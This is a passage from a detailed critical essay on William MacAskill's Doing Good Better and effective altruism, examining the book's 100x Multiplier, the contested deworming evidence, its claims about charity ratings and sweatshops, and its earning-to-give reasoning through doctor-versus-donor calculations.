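# William MacAskill's Doing Good Better (2015) and what became of its arguments

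## What the book is and the claim it starts from

*Doing Good Better* is a 2015 book for general readers by the philosopher William MacAskill. It introduces effective altruism, which means using evidence and careful reasoning to find what does the most good with given resources, and then doing it. The name also refers to the movement built on that aim, which MacAskill helped found. He was a 28-year-old lecturer at Oxford when the book came out. According to the movement's own page for the book, he stayed there until 2024 and is now a senior research fellow at Forethought, an organisation he cofounded.

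### Origins, editions and plan

The book grew out of two organisations that MacAskill cofounded. As a graduate student he had begun giving to charity and wanted to know where his money would do the most good. He and Toby Ord, a postdoctoral researcher at Oxford, compared the cost-effectiveness (the good done per unit of money) of charities that fight poverty in developing countries, and concluded that the best were hundreds of times as cost-effective as the merely good. In 2009 they cofounded Giving What We Can, whose members pledge at least 10 per cent of their income to such charities. In 2011 MacAskill cofounded 80,000 Hours, which advises people on careers and is named after the number of hours in a typical working life. He relies on estimates from GiveWell, a charity evaluator started at about the same time as Giving What We Can by Holden Karnofsky and Elie Hassenfeld, who had left jobs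 as analysts at a New York hedge fund to found it.

Gotham Books published the American edition in July 2015, with the subtitle *Effective Altruism and How You Can Make a Difference*. The British edition, from Guardian Faber in August, promised "a Radical New Way to Make a Difference" instead, and the bookseller Foyles lists a tenth-anniversary paperback for January 2026. As MacAskill (2015), in *Doing Good Better*, lays it out, the first part gives a chapter to each of five questions:

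- How many people benefit, and by how much? The aim is to describe any good deed as a change in people's lives.
- Is this the most effective thing you can do? Doing some good is not enough if the same money would do far more elsewhere.
- Is this area neglected? Where many people already give, they have usually taken the best opportunities. What counts is marginal value, the good done by one more dollar or one more doctor, and this can be far below the average.
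- What would have happened otherwise? Counterfactual impact is the difference between what happens if you act and what would have happened if you had not.
- What are the chances of success, and how good would success be? The tool here is expected value: multiply the value of each outcome by its probability and add up the results.

The review *Doing Good Better* (2015), on the blog of MacAskill's own organisation Giving What We Can, explains the last of these with a coin toss that pays $2 on heads and costs $1 on tails. Each toss is worth (0.5 × $2) − (0.5 × $1), or 50 cents, on average. By the same arithmetic, a career with a small chance of doing a great deal of good, such as politics, can be a better choice than a safe job that does a modest amount.

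The second part applies the questions to choosing charities, consumer goods, careers and causes. Most of the first reviewers liked the book. The economist Alex Tabarrok called it excellent in a review on Marginal Revolution. *Library Journal* recommended it but found some conclusions, such as the defence of sweatshop goods, hard to accept.

### Comparing unlike benefits

To answer the first question, MacAskill uses a unit from health economics, the quality-adjusted life-year (QALY). One QALY is a year of life in full health. A year in worse health counts as a fraction of a QALY, which researchers determine by asking people to rate the condition.

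Amia Srinivasan, in *Stop the Robot Apocalypse*, a long and mostly hostile review for the *London Review of Books*, works through the book's example. A year with untreated AIDS counts as 0.5 QALYs, a year with AIDS on antiretroviral drugs as 0.9, and a year of blindness as 0.4. Giving the drugs to a 40-year-old patient raises the quality of the next five years by 0.4 and then adds five more years at 0.9:

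(0.4 × 5) + (0.9 × 5) = 6.5 QALYs

Curing a blind 20-year-old who will live to 70 raises the quality of fifty years by 0.6:

0.6 × 50 = 30 QALYs

So if the two treatments cost the same, treating the blind patient does about 4.6 times as much good. If the cure for blindness cost ten times as much as the other treatment, the money would do more good if spent on the other patient.

The ratings are the weak point. Srinivasan notes that people on dialysis rate their lives at 0.56, while people who do not need it guess 0.39. She suggests that dialysis may be less bad than healthy people imagine, or so bad that patients forget how much better life was before. Restoring a dialysis patient to full health is worth 0.44 QALYs a year on the patients' figure and 0.61 on the other, a difference of nearly 40 per cent. That is enough to reverse a close decision between two hospital treatments, but it matters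 much less for the comparisons MacAskill cares about most. He puts the benefit of bed nets against malaria at five hundred times that of spending the same sum on treating Kaposi's sarcoma, a cancer common in people with HIV. No plausible disagreement over ratings would close a gap of that size, though an error in the cost or in the estimate of deaths prevented might.

### The 100x Multiplier

Before taking up any of the five questions, the book makes a claim about where the reader's income ranks in the world. The claim opens the first chapter, which Barnes & Noble reprints. By MacAskill's figures, a person earning $52,000 a year was in the richest 1 per cent of humanity, and the typical American worker, earning $28,000, was in the richest 5 per cent. About 1.22 billion people lived on less than $1.50 a day. MacAskill explains that this figure already accounts for lower prices in poor countries.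 It represents what $1.50 would buy in the United States, and it includes the value of food that farmers grow and eat themselves.

He then asks how much more a dollar is worth to a very poor person than to the reader. His main evidence is a graph by the economists Betsey Stevenson and Justin Wolfers that plots people's incomes against how they rated their satisfaction with their lives, from 0 to 10. Each doubling of income goes with the same rise in reported satisfaction, whether from $1,000 to $2,000 or from $80,000 to $160,000.

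That pattern is a logarithmic curve. If W is well-being and y is income, then

W = a + b log y

where a and b are constants. The extra well-being from one more dollar is the slope of the curve, b / y, so the value of a dollar is inversely proportional to the income of whoever gets it. MacAskill's poor Indian farmer earns $220 a year. Doubling his income costs $220, doubling the American worker's costs $28,000, and the two gain equally. The ratio is

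28,000 / 220 ≈ 127

MacAskill rounds this down to what he calls the 100x Multiplier, the claim that people in rich countries can expect to benefit others at least a hundred times as much as they can benefit themselves at the same cost. He compares it to a happy hour at which a beer for yourself costs five dollars and a beer for someone else costs five cents.

The derivation needs several assumptions. MacAskill acknowledges one when he supposes, "very simplistically", that making the reader a dollar poorer makes the farmer a dollar richer. In *Updated References & Errata*, MacAskill (2025) estimates that about 83 cents of each dollar given to GiveDirectly, a charity that gives cash to poor households, reaches recipients. He also gives newer incomes of $42,220 for the median American and $286 for the average GiveDirectly recipient. The ratio between them is about 148, or a little over 120 after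 adjusting for the money that doesn't reach recipients.

The figure of one hundred also assumes that the recipient is among the very poorest. An income of $220 a year is 60 cents a day, far below the $1.50 line for extreme poverty. For someone living exactly on that line, the same division gives about 51, so a donor whose gifts reach people near the line should expect roughly half the stated figure.

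The full ratio also holds only if the gift is small or spread over many people. A raise of $28,000 doubles the American's income once. Given to a single farmer, the same $28,000 would raise his income from $220 to $28,220, which is about seven doublings, so it would do him about seven times as much good, not 127 times. Finally, the argument depends on answers on the 0 to 10 scale meaning the same thing in rural India and in Ohio, and on the step from 3 to 4 being as large as the step from 7 to 8.

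### Guzey's objections and MacAskill's reply

In November 2018 the blogger Alexey Guzey attacked the Multiplier and several other parts of the book in *William MacAskill misrepresents the evidence underlying his key arguments*. He objects that the graph shows only a correlation, and MacAskill himself warns later in the book that correlation is not causation. Guzey also points to MacAskill's earlier "100 times more effective" argument for deworming charities, which relied on an estimate in *Disease Control Priorities*, a reference work on global health. GiveWell found in 2011 that this estimate was about 100 times too optimistic. Guzey writes that MacAskill knew this and still went on to introduce a hundredfold multiplier.

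MacAskill admitted in his reply that in 2010 he had been badly wrong about how reliable such estimates were, but said that the Multiplier did not use them. He granted that the graph alone shows only a correlation, but thought it obvious that income improves lives over the range in question, since it buys food, shelter, painkillers and medical care. He also pointed to other evidence from the book. When researchers ask people how they feel at moments through the day, the benefit of extra income falls off even faster than on the logarithmic curve. Economists who infer the value of money from the choices of people and governments usually find a logarithmic curve or a steeper fall. One such estimate he cites, by Groom and Maddison, makes the value of a dollar proportional to 1 / y^1.5, which would raise the ratio from 127 to more than 1,400.

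His remaining evidence compares the cost of health programmes rather than relying on happiness surveys. American health experts considered a programme good value if it cost less than $50,000 per QALY, while bed nets in poor countries could provide a QALY for about $100, a ratio of 500. MacAskill now gives a benchmark of $100,000 and a cost of $120 or $240, depending on how one converts lives into QALYs, which puts the ratio between 400 and 850.

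Guzey is right that the argument as printed moves from a correlation to a cause. The mistake matters less than it seems to, because b, the strength of the effect, cancels out. If money did only half as much for happiness as the graph suggests, for rich and poor alike, a dollar would do half as much for both the farmer and the American, and the ratio would still be 127. The ratio would fall if the effect were weaker among the poor than among the rich. Guzey pointed to Nigeria, where satisfaction rises more slowly with income than it does in the United States. MacAskill answered, judging the graph by eye, that of the nine poorest countries on it, only Nigeria and South Africa had flatter lines. That is weak evidence for a precise number, but if the effect in poor countries were half as strong, the ratio would still be above 60.

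The objection about the old estimate bears more on the health evidence than on the income argument. An estimate was once wrong by a factor of 100, and another such error could cut a ratio of 500 to 5. But GiveWell's estimate of the cost of saving a life through its top charities has moved only from about $3,400 in the book to about $4,200 in the 2025 update, a small change for a decade of scrutiny. The claim that a dollar does tens of times as much good for someone very poor as for someone rich seems safe. "At least one hundred" is a fair guess for well-chosen giving, but MacAskill states it more firmly than the graph supports.

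### How much the view asks

MacAskill defines the altruism in effective altruism as improving the lives of others. It need not involve sacrifice, so doing good while living comfortably still counts. Effectiveness means doing the most good possible with whatever resources one has, rather than just some good. He compares effective altruism to science, describing it as an honest and impartial attempt to work out what is best for the world, with a commitment to act on the answer. The point about sacrifice was already circulating in the movement. In *Altruism isn't about sacrifice*, Jeff Kaufman (2013) wrote that he chose his altruistic activities to do as much as possible with as little sacrifice as possible.

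Srinivasan thinks the two halves pull apart. Behind the book she sees Peter Singer's 1972 argument that someone who buys luxuries while children die abroad is like someone who lets a child drown to keep his clothes clean. Followed through, the argument condemns nearly all spending on oneself. MacAskill asks instead for a tenth of one's income, then a bit more each year, and tells donors that a "cushy lifestyle" is fine. So, she argues, either effective altruism requires the most good possible, which would upend almost everyone's life, or it asks only that people try to make things better, which every decent person already accepts. In the second case she cannot see what moral insight it adds. (She was not unmoved by the book. Halfway through it she set up a regular donation to GiveDirectly.)

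The Multiplier makes the demanding reading harder to avoid. Someone on $28,000 who gives away a tenth has $25,200 left, and the next dollar still does about 115 times as much good for the farmer as for the giver. If the giver gives away half, the ratio falls to 64, and it reaches 1 only when the giver is as poor as the farmer. The first chapter gives no reason to stop at 10 per cent, and in his 2016 review, *Moral Renegades*, Robert Mark Simpson likewise finds no natural threshold at which a person can be sure of having given enough.

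One defence is practical. Tabarrok, in his review for Marginal Revolution, says the view does not need saintly altruism, only a culture in which people take pride in how they give as well as in how much. A modest request may also raise more money in total than a harsh one, and about 11,500 people had taken the 10 per cent pledge by 2026. This is a sensible strategy but an incomplete answer to Srinivasan, because it explains why a movement should ask for a tenth but does not settle whether people owe more.

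MacAskill's later answer is to drop the moral requirement. *The Definition of Effective Altruism* treats effective altruism as a project, like science, and makes no claim about how much anyone must give up. A person can join in while holding any view about the size of the duty. Jeff Sebo (2024) sees a problem with this. Critics have long complained that utilitarianism, the theory that one should always produce the most well-being, may be "esoteric", meaning that by its own standard nobody should accept it in practice. A theory could be esoteric and still be true, but it is less clear that a practical project could be esoteric and still be correct, so effective altruists may be better protected from one objection but more exposed to another. Inside the movement, *Clarifying the core of effective altruism* makes nearly the opposite of the usual complaint. It argues that a definition this thin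 does not even defend being moral, and that a movement can fail by demanding too little to give its members a sense of purpose.

The book contains a better reply to this dilemma than the later definition does. Besides "make things better" and "do the most good possible", the book makes a third claim, that whatever amount a person decides to give should go where it does the most good. This claim sets no level of sacrifice, so it avoids the demanding side of the dilemma, and it is far from universally accepted. The common view is that a donor may give to any decent charity she likes. Srinivasan holds something close to this view, since later in the same review she defends personal attachments against MacAskill's insistence that they should not decide where money goes. The later definition describes a "project" and makes no claims about what anyone ought to do, so it cannot include the third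 claim and gives up the part of the book that people dispute.

The third claim matters more to donors the more charities differ in effectiveness. If the best charities were 10 per cent better than ordinary ones, ignoring the difference would be a minor lapse. MacAskill thinks they are hundreds of times better, and he needs evidence from particular programmes to support this.

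## How the claims about water pumps, worm pills and sweatshops have held up

The book opens with a failed programme and a successful one. The failure is the PlayPump, a merry-go-round that pumps groundwater as children play on it. Trevor Field, who worked in magazine advertising in South Africa, bought the patent, and by 2009 his charity had installed 1,800 PlayPumps in four African countries. Jay-Z had raised money for it, and Laura Bush, then First Lady, had awarded it a $16.4 million grant.

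According to MacAskill, no one had really considered whether the PlayPump was practical. An ordinary merry-go-round keeps spinning once it is moving, but a PlayPump needs constant force, so the children tired and the village women often ended up pushing it. It cost $14,000, four times as much as the hand pumps it competed with. A hand pump with a cylinder of the same size delivered 1,300 litres an hour, five times as much as a PlayPump. The PlayPump therefore cost about twenty times as much for the same flow of water.

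MacAskill's account of the PlayPump has held up. He concedes on his errata page that one of the two critical reports he relied on, which carried UNICEF's logo, was a draft that UNICEF released by mistake and never approved. But the other report came from a separate Swiss organisation, and the Case Foundation, the PlayPump's main American backer, publicly called the programme a failure. MacAskill links to a letter of protest from the director of the charity that still installs the pumps, but stands by his assessment.

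### The Kenyan deworming trial

The book's success story, deworming, has held up less well. In Kenya in the 1990s the economist Michael Kremer persuaded a Dutch charity to test its school programmes with randomised controlled trials, in which chance decides who receives a programme, so that researchers can attribute later differences to it. Flip charts and extra teachers had no measurable effect, and textbooks raised test scores only for the strongest pupils. Pills against intestinal worms seemed to do far more. By the book's account, they cut absence from school by 25 per cent, and $100 bought ten extra years of schooling, or five cents a day at about 200 school days a year. Ten years later the children who had taken the pills were working 3.4 hours more a week and earning 20 per cent more than the others.

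The trial covered 75 primary schools with about 31,000 pupils. The researchers divided the schools into three groups of 25 and introduced the programme in steps, as Davey, Aiken and colleagues (2015) describe in *Re-analysis of health and educational impacts of a school-based deworming programme*:

| | 1998 | 1999 | After the study |
|---|---|---|---|
| Group 1 | Treated | Treated | Treated |
| Group 2 | Untreated | Treated | Treated |
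| Group 3 | Untreated | Untreated | Treated |

Treated schools received health lessons and a drug against soil-transmitted worms such as hookworm. Those where schistosomiasis (a worm disease that people catch from infested water) was common also received a second drug. Nobody received a placebo. Fieldworkers visited unannounced and noted which pupils were there. The researchers treated whole schools because a child without worms stops spreading eggs, so the pills also protect classmates who never took them. They used a systematic method on a spreadsheet, rather than chance, to decide which schools went first, so Davey and colleagues call the trial "quasi-randomised".

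Group 3 eventually got the pills too, so the ten-year follow-up had no untreated group and instead compared Groups 1 and 2 with Group 3. Groups 1 and 2 had received an average of 2.41 more years of deworming, according to GiveWell's *Combination Deworming* (2013, last updated in 2025). Much of the gain in earnings came from people moving into manufacturing jobs.

### The reanalyses of July 2015

Two reanalyses of the trial appeared in the *International Journal of Epidemiology* on 22 July 2015, the same month as the book's American edition, although working-paper versions had been public since October 2014. The dispute that followed became known as the "worm wars".

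The first reanalysis, a companion paper with the same title by Aiken, Davey and colleagues (2015), repeated the original calculations and found several mistakes, the most important being a coding error in the estimate of how far the benefits spread to neighbouring schools. According to GiveWell's *New deworming reanalyses and Cochrane review* (2015), the corrections reduced the total effect on attendance, counting neighbouring schools, from 7.5 percentage points to 3.9, and it was no longer statistically significant. Most of the new uncertainty came from schools between three and six kilometres away, and the effect remained significant when they were excluded.

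Davey and colleagues instead applied the methods epidemiologists use for medical trials. They calculated an odds ratio for pupils being present, where 1 means the programme made no difference. The ratio was 1.48 for 1998 (95 per cent confidence interval 0.88 to 2.52), 1.23 for 1999 (1.01 to 1.51) and 1.82 for the two years combined (1.74 to 1.91). The combined figure ought to lie between the yearly ones, and they suspected it was higher because it included a comparison of Group 2 with itself before and after treatment, which is not randomised. They concluded that the study gave some evidence of better attendance, with a high risk of bias, and no evidence of better exam results.

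The trial's researchers replied in *The Case for Mass Treatment of Intestinal Helminths in Endemic Areas* (2015) that their main findings still held after the corrections. They also objected that Davey and colleagues had counted pupils as treated from January, before the pills arrived, and had split the data into halves too small to show an effect. A review on the World Bank's development blog also found that the stated reason for splitting the data was confused.

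The defenders have the stronger argument here. The estimates for both years point in the same direction, and splitting the data in a way that discards information naturally widens the intervals. Deworming probably did raise attendance in these schools, though perhaps by half as much as the book says. An extra day of school would then cost ten cents instead of five, which is still very cheap. The larger problem is that trials elsewhere have not found the same effect.

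### Other trials and the earnings result

GiveWell (2017) compares three reviews of those trials. The 2015 Cochrane review covered 45 trials and found substantial evidence that treating all children in an area does not improve average nutrition, school performance or survival. The 2016 Campbell review covered 56 short-term trials and found little effect from treating soil-transmitted worms and a possible weight gain from treating schistosomiasis. A third review, by Kevin Croke and colleagues, was more optimistic, but the three disagree less than their conclusions suggest, as their estimates converge on a gain of roughly 0.1 kg per child. The Campbell team found an average improvement of 1 per cent in attendance, with an interval from −1 to 3. In 2019 the team wrote in *Mass deworming for improving health and cognition of children* that the case for deworming as a cheap way to improve attendance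 was "not proven".

None of this directly refutes the earnings result. The Cochrane review left out the long-term follow-ups because their control groups had eventually received treatment. But if the pills barely change children's weight, blood or test scores, it is hard to see how they could raise adult incomes by a fifth. GiveWell accepts that this counts against the finding. It also points out that El Niño struck during the trial, and that the Kenyan children had much heavier infections than children in most places where programmes now operate.

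Guzey read the follow-up and found that the book had overstated its results. The 20 per cent rise applied only to non-students with wage employment. In the full sample, earnings outside agriculture were 15 per cent higher, but the standard error was nearly as large as the effect (96 shillings against 112), so chance could easily explain the difference. He also noticed that a 2011 draft reported no effect on haemoglobin, happiness or an index of well-being, and that the published paper omitted all three. He does not accuse the researchers of hiding these results, and two of them told him that referees or ordinary rewriting might explain the omission.

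MacAskill conceded that he should have said the figure covered only wage earners. He added that including people with no earnings, or with erratic profits from self-employment, makes any real effect harder to detect. That is true, but it doesn't justify presenting the figure as if it applied to everyone who had taken the pills.

Guzey also complained that MacAskill judged textbooks by test scores but deworming by attendance, without mentioning that deworming had not raised test scores either. MacAskill replied that textbooks can only work by helping children learn, whereas deworming might also work by improving their health. That is a fair reason to measure more than test scores for deworming, but it doesn't justify leaving them out. MacAskill agreed that days in school have no value in themselves, so ten years of schooling for $100 is much less impressive if the pupils learned nothing measurable.

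Later surveys of the same people have given deworming some further support. SoGive, a group that analyses charities, notes that those treated for more years still earned and spent more 15 and 20 years later. But the gap in earnings has narrowed. GiveWell reads the three surveys as showing a gap of about 26 per cent after 10 years, 7 per cent after 15 and 4 per cent after 20. These figures are noisy and come from one group of people, but critics argued that GiveWell should allow for the decline, and it lowered its estimates by about 10 per cent.

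### Why a doubtful programme can still score well

GiveWell went on recommending deworming through all this because the pills cost so little. It cited an estimate, based on the ten-year follow-up, that the gains were worth $55.26 per child, for a cost of $1.07. The benefit is about 52 times the cost. If there is only a 2 per cent chance that the effect is real, and nothing happens otherwise, the expected benefit is

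0.02 × $55.26 ≈ $1.11

which is slightly more than the cost. So a donor who thinks the result is very probably wrong can still rate deworming about as highly as handing poor people the money.

GiveWell's model is less crude but follows the same logic. It pools the surveys into an income gain of roughly 11 per cent, then counts only 13 per cent of that, which leaves a gain of about 1.4 per cent. GiveWell chose this discount by weighing the surveys against the gain of about 1 per cent that would be expected from better health and other known mechanisms. The result depends almost entirely on the discount, which no trial can determine. Guzey points out that in 2014 GiveWell's optimistic and pessimistic estimates for one deworming charity, Deworm the World, differed by a factor of 2,118. The book was wrong to call the evidence for that charity "fairly robust" and the evidence for another "very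 robust", even if donating to them was a reasonable bet.

MacAskill came round to much the same view. On his errata page he writes that he could have been clearer about the uncertainty, and that the argument for deworming depends on cheap pills and plausible benefits. He asks readers to imagine having a dozen worms in their stomach and being offered a 50-cent pill that might raise their future earnings. Most people would take it, but the example assumes that the patient has worms, whereas mass programmes treat everyone without testing. The Cochrane review separates the two cases and says that treatment may help children known to be infected.

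The book opens by contrasting deworming with the PlayPump to show what careful evidence can achieve that enthusiasm cannot. The remaining case for deworming is that it has a small chance of a large benefit, which fits the book's later chapter on expected value much better than its opening.

### GiveWell's retreat from deworming

In August 2022 GiveWell removed four deworming programmes from its list of top charities. It explained in *Changes to our top charity criteria, and a new giving option* that the list would now include only programmes with a high likelihood of substantial impact, not those with a small chance of an enormous one. GiveWell said that its view of deworming had not changed and that it would keep funding deworming programmes from a separate fund. By the Happier Lives Institute's count, GiveWell had directed over $163 million to deworming charities since 2010. Dan Stein,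 chief economist at the research organisation IDinsight, told Green (2022), in *GiveWell drops four deworming programs*, that the evidence came from "one study in one region". He still thought deworming was a good investment, and he saw the new criteria as an overdue clarification.

In explaining a $1.4 million grant to Deworm the World, GiveWell (2025) writes that it no longer considers deworming a high priority and intends to reduce its funding over time. It is ending support in Kenya and Pakistan but continuing in four Nigerian states, where it had earlier estimated the programme at 11 to 15 times the value of cash transfers. Part of the reason for the cuts is that treatment has reduced infections. In Kenya, the share of children with soil-transmitted worms fell from about 32 per cent in 2012 to 6 per cent a decade later, so most pills there now go to children who don't have worms. If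 treatment stops altogether, infections may return.

GiveWell's *Lookback* (2025) reviews past grants in India and estimates their value at 8 times GiveWell's benchmark, with a plausible range from 2 to 16. The funding threshold is about 10, but GiveWell says it would make the grants again. The charity's own publicity is more confident. Evidence Action's *Giving Multiplier × Deworm the World* reports that the programme treated 183 million children in 2025, and promises better attendance, weight gain, higher future earnings and a return of $169 on every dollar.

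### Charity Navigator and chief executives' pay

MacAskill also argues that donors judge charities by the wrong numbers. He mainly criticises Charity Navigator, a widely used American rating service. He imagines a charity that gives doughnuts to hungry police officers, spends 0.1 per cent of its budget on overheads and pays its chief executive nothing. It would score very well on the usual financial measures but do almost no good. He also gives a real example, Books For Africa, which had overheads of 0.8 per cent and the top rating for seven years running, although there was no good evidence that its books helped anyone.

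Guzey checked the passage that MacAskill quotes from Charity Navigator and found that Charity Navigator goes on to warn that larger charities need a strong infrastructure and that a claim of zero overheads is unlikely to be true. On the same page, Charity Navigator advises donors to prefer a charity that meets its goals under a well-paid head to one that fails to meet them under an underpaid head.

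The second error MacAskill admitted was giving readers the impression that Charity Navigator included chief executives' pay in its ratings. It published their pay and compiled lists of the best and worst paid, but did not use pay to rate charities. He was right to keep the rest of his argument, because the ratings did reward low overheads and the doughnut charity would still have scored well on them.

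### Sweatshops and Fairtrade

MacAskill also argues against boycotting clothes made in sweatshops. In poor countries, he says, sweatshop jobs are often the good ones, and the alternatives are farm labour, scavenging or no work. Bolivians risk deportation to work in Brazilian sweatshops. When an American bill threatened to ban imports made by children, Bangladeshi factories dismissed tens of thousands of child workers, and many ended up in worse work. He concludes that a boycott may hurt the people it is supposed to help, and that shoppers would do better to buy the cheaper goods and give the savings to an effective charity. According to the updated notes, sweatshop earnings are $7.65 a day in Bangladesh and $13.17 in Haiti, against an extreme-poverty line of $2.80.

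Those figures compare sweatshop workers with the very poor in general, but the argument depends on what the same workers would have earned elsewhere. *The Impacts of Industrial and Entrepreneurial Work on Income and Health* (2018) reports a trial by the economists Christopher Blattman and Stefan Dercon that provides this comparison. Five Ethiopian firms with more applicants than vacancies offered jobs at random. Of the 947 applicants, most of them young women, some were offered a job, some received $300 and a short business course, and the rest received nothing.

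After a year the people with job offers were earning no more than those who got nothing. The factories gave steadier hours but paid less per hour than informal work such as market trading. Most recruits quit within months, and factory work increased serious health problems. The people who received the $300 were earning 33 per cent more than the comparison group. Four years later, in a follow-up with Simon Franklin, nearly all the differences had disappeared. The former factory workers' health had recovered, and many grant recipients had given up their businesses.

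The trial undermines the claim that factory jobs are much better than the alternatives, at least for these applicants and these firms, not all of which were sweatshops in the usual sense. It does not support boycotts, because many applicants used factory work as a stopgap when other income failed, and a boycott would take that option away. The trial also could not test whether factories make a whole country richer over decades, which many economists consider their main benefit. MacAskill's advice to shoppers therefore holds up better than his description of the jobs. The first-year results also support his suggestion of giving people money instead, though the gain did not last.

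MacAskill objects to Fairtrade because little of the extra price reaches poor growers, and because certified farms are often in middle-income countries such as Costa Rica rather than the poorest ones. In 2023 Fairtrade raised its minimum price for washed arabica coffee from $1.40 to $1.80 a pound. That helps certified growers when market prices are low, but it does not change who is certified or how much of the mark-up shops keep. For someone who wants to help the very poor, buying ordinary coffee and donating the difference still looks better.

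### Corrections and the anniversary edition

MacAskill's errata page lists a few dozen corrections to the first edition. Most fix small errors, such as the claim that D. A. Henderson, who led the campaign against smallpox, received a knighthood from the king of Thailand. But one correction reverses the evidence for the book's advice to stop eating chicken. The book reported that the agricultural economist Bailey Norwood gave the lives of chickens raised for meat a welfare score of −1, but his actual score was +3. Only breeding birds, which are far fewer, had a negative score, so his figures imply that eating chicken increases animal welfare overall. MacAskill kept the advice, arguing that other evidence shows Norwood's estimate is too high.

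The tenth-anniversary edition, with data to March 2025, revises the text. In the first edition, MacAskill wrote that nobody had applied randomised trials to development before Kremer. He now writes that people had "rarely" done so, and the notes mention a health and family-planning project in Bangladesh in the 1970s. He also now describes the United States as having "little" extreme poverty instead of none. The figure for children killed by diarrhoea each year changes from 760,000 to 370,000, and the figure for animals in factory farms changes from 50 billion to 85 billion. The first edition's figure of $217 billion for cancer treatment turned out to be an estimate of a funding gap, and the new figure is $168 billion.

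A publishing error left the 2015 references in the new edition, so MacAskill posted the updated ones online. He had also said in his reply to Guzey that he was correcting the errata page on the earnings result and Charity Navigator. In July 2026 the page had neither correction.

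## Counterfactual impact and earning to give, in the case of a doctor who donates

MacAskill applies the logic of a randomised trial to careers by asking how much better the world goes if you take a job than if you don't. His main example is Greg Lewis, a British doctor who, at 17, wrote on his medical school application that he wanted to spend his career helping others. Lewis later tried to work out how many lives he would save.

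### How many lives a doctor saves

Lewis found almost no research on the question. The closest was work by the epidemiologist John Bunker and colleagues, who took the benefits of common treatments from clinical trials and added them up across the population. In the revised version of his calculation, 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 1)*, Lewis credits medicine with five extra years of life per person and with relieving five years of poorer health. He counts each year of poorer health as a quarter of a year lost. The total is 5 + (5 × 0.25), or 6.25 disability-adjusted life-years (DALYs). A DALY is a year of healthy life lost to illness or early death, roughly the reverse of a QALY. Britain has about three doctors per 1,000 people, so each doctor's share is

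6.25 × 1,000 / 3 ≈ 2,100 DALYs

over a career. Lewis treats 30 DALYs as one life, which gives 70 lives.

That is an average, and Lewis wanted to know what one more doctor adds. When he left clinical practice there was no "Greg-shaped hole" in the health service, because the remaining doctors took over his most important work and dropped their own least important tasks. To put a number on this, he plotted each country's burden of disease against its supply of doctors. The curve he fitted in 80,000 Hours' *How many lives does a doctor save? (Part 2)* is

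D = 25,060 + 500,000 / (n + 8.96)

where D is the DALYs lost each year per 100,000 people and n is the number of doctors per 100,000. (His footnote prints 50,000, but only 500,000 reproduces his results.) Britain has 300 doctors per 100,000 people. One more prevents about 5 DALYs a year, or 200 over forty years, which is about seven lives.

On the same curve, adding a doctor in a country with only 20 per 100,000 people brings more than a hundred times as much benefit. That fits MacAskill's estimate that a doctor in a very poor country adds about a hundred times as much as one in Britain. But poor countries have worse health for many reasons besides a lack of doctors. When Lewis allowed for wealth, education, sanitation and inequality, the British figure fell by half, to about three lives per career, and was no longer statistically significant. In *How can doctors do the most good?*, an interview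 with Stafforini that was part of the research for MacAskill's book, Lewis estimated that doctors do about ten times as much good by working in a poor country.

Medical schools have a fixed number of places and turn away good applicants, so a person who decides not to apply mostly affects who becomes a doctor, not how many doctors there are. Nurses and laboratory staff also deserve some of the credit for what medicine achieves. Lewis thinks these two points should each lower the estimate further, by at least half, and he settles on one or two lives saved per career.

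His first version was more generous. In the last part of Lewis's *How many lives does a doctor save?*, Benjamin Todd, who cofounded 80,000 Hours with MacAskill, reasoned that each extra person willing to be a doctor slightly lowers wages, so hospitals hire about 0.6 more doctors. (The elasticities he assumed, 0.5 for demand and 0.75 for supply, give 0.5 / 1.25, or 0.4.) He then argued that the people displaced would be the weakest doctors, who do little good, so replacement takes almost nothing away from the new doctor's impact. This argument requires medical schools to reliably identify the worst future doctors, while the revised series assumes only that they can choose a slightly better class.

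| Lives saved per British career | Lewis, first version | Stafforini interview | 80,000 Hours, revised |
|---|---|---|---|
| Average doctor | 90 | 80 | 70 |
| One more doctor | 25 | 20 to 30 | 7 |
| Allowing for wealth and other causes of health | not separated | 6 | 3 |
| Allowing for replacement or shared credit | about 25 | 3 or fewer | 1 or 2 |

### How many lives a donor saves

MacAskill sets against the doctor someone who is earning to give, which means choosing a well-paid career in order to donate much of the income. His financier gives $50,000 a year for 40 years to the Against Malaria Foundation, which supplies bed nets. At the book's price of $3,400 per life, that saves

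$50,000 × 40 / $3,400 ≈ 588 lives

The case for earning to give is stronger when you consider who would otherwise have the job. The Atlantic's *The Most Efficient Way to Save a Life* (2015) reports the argument that if you don't get a job at Oxfam, somebody just as capable and generous will, whereas the "next person up" for a job at an investment bank would probably not give half the salary away.

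The cost of saving a life has risen since, partly through inflation. GiveWell's *Our Top Charities* (2025) puts it at $5,500 for its recent grants to the Against Malaria Foundation, which reduces the financier's total to 364. For GiveWell's other three top charities, it is between $3,500 and $4,500. In May 2026 GiveWell approved its largest grant so far, $276 million for nets in the Democratic Republic of the Congo. According to GiveWell's *Against Malaria Foundation* (2026), the grant should prevent 67,000 deaths, or one for every $4,100. GiveWell reasons counterfactually here too. The money will help buy 92 million nets, but GiveWell credits the grant with only 46 million, because another funder would otherwise have bought some of them.

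None of these changes would make a British doctor do more good than the financier. Even if that doctor saved seven lives, saving a life through donations would have to cost more than $285,000 before the financier did less good. A doctor in a very poor country comes much closer to the financier. Srinivasan reports a figure of 300 lives over such a career, while TIME's *How to Do Well When You Do Good* gives Lewis's estimate as four a year, or 160 over forty years. At $5,500 a life, the financier saves only slightly more lives than the higher figure.

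But a doctor can also donate. Lewis's first version took the average British doctor's salary as £69,952 and assumed the doctor gave away a tenth of it for 43 years. That is about £300,000, or $480,000 at the exchange rate Lewis used for 2013, enough to save 87 lives at $5,500 each. So an ordinary doctor who gives a tenth does far more good by donating than by treating patients. Moving to finance would save another 277 lives, provided the former doctor actually gave $50,000 every year.

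Lewis's own first years of work show the same pattern. In *Saving the world and healing the sick*, he reports that he earned £33,214 and gave away £10,836 in the year to July 2014. Counting only the half of his first year's giving that went to global health charities, he estimates that it saved 1.6 lives, compared with about 0.1 through his work. He was soon giving about half his income, and said he hardly missed the luxuries.

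In TIME's summary of the book, Lewis chooses a specialty in which he could work towards $200,000 a year and give away up to half. He says in the revised series that he planned something like this but never did it. He left clinical practice for other work, which he expects will do even more good.

### Taking a harmful job

MacAskill once argued that if someone else would do most of the good a doctor does, someone else would also do most of the harm a banker does. On this view, a donor who turns down a harmful job does not prevent the harm, because another person takes the job and keeps the salary instead of donating it. In a 2014 academic paper, he compared the philanthropic banker to Oskar Schindler, who made munitions for the Nazis to save 1,200 Jews. If Schindler had refused, another manufacturer would have supplied the arms without saving anyone.

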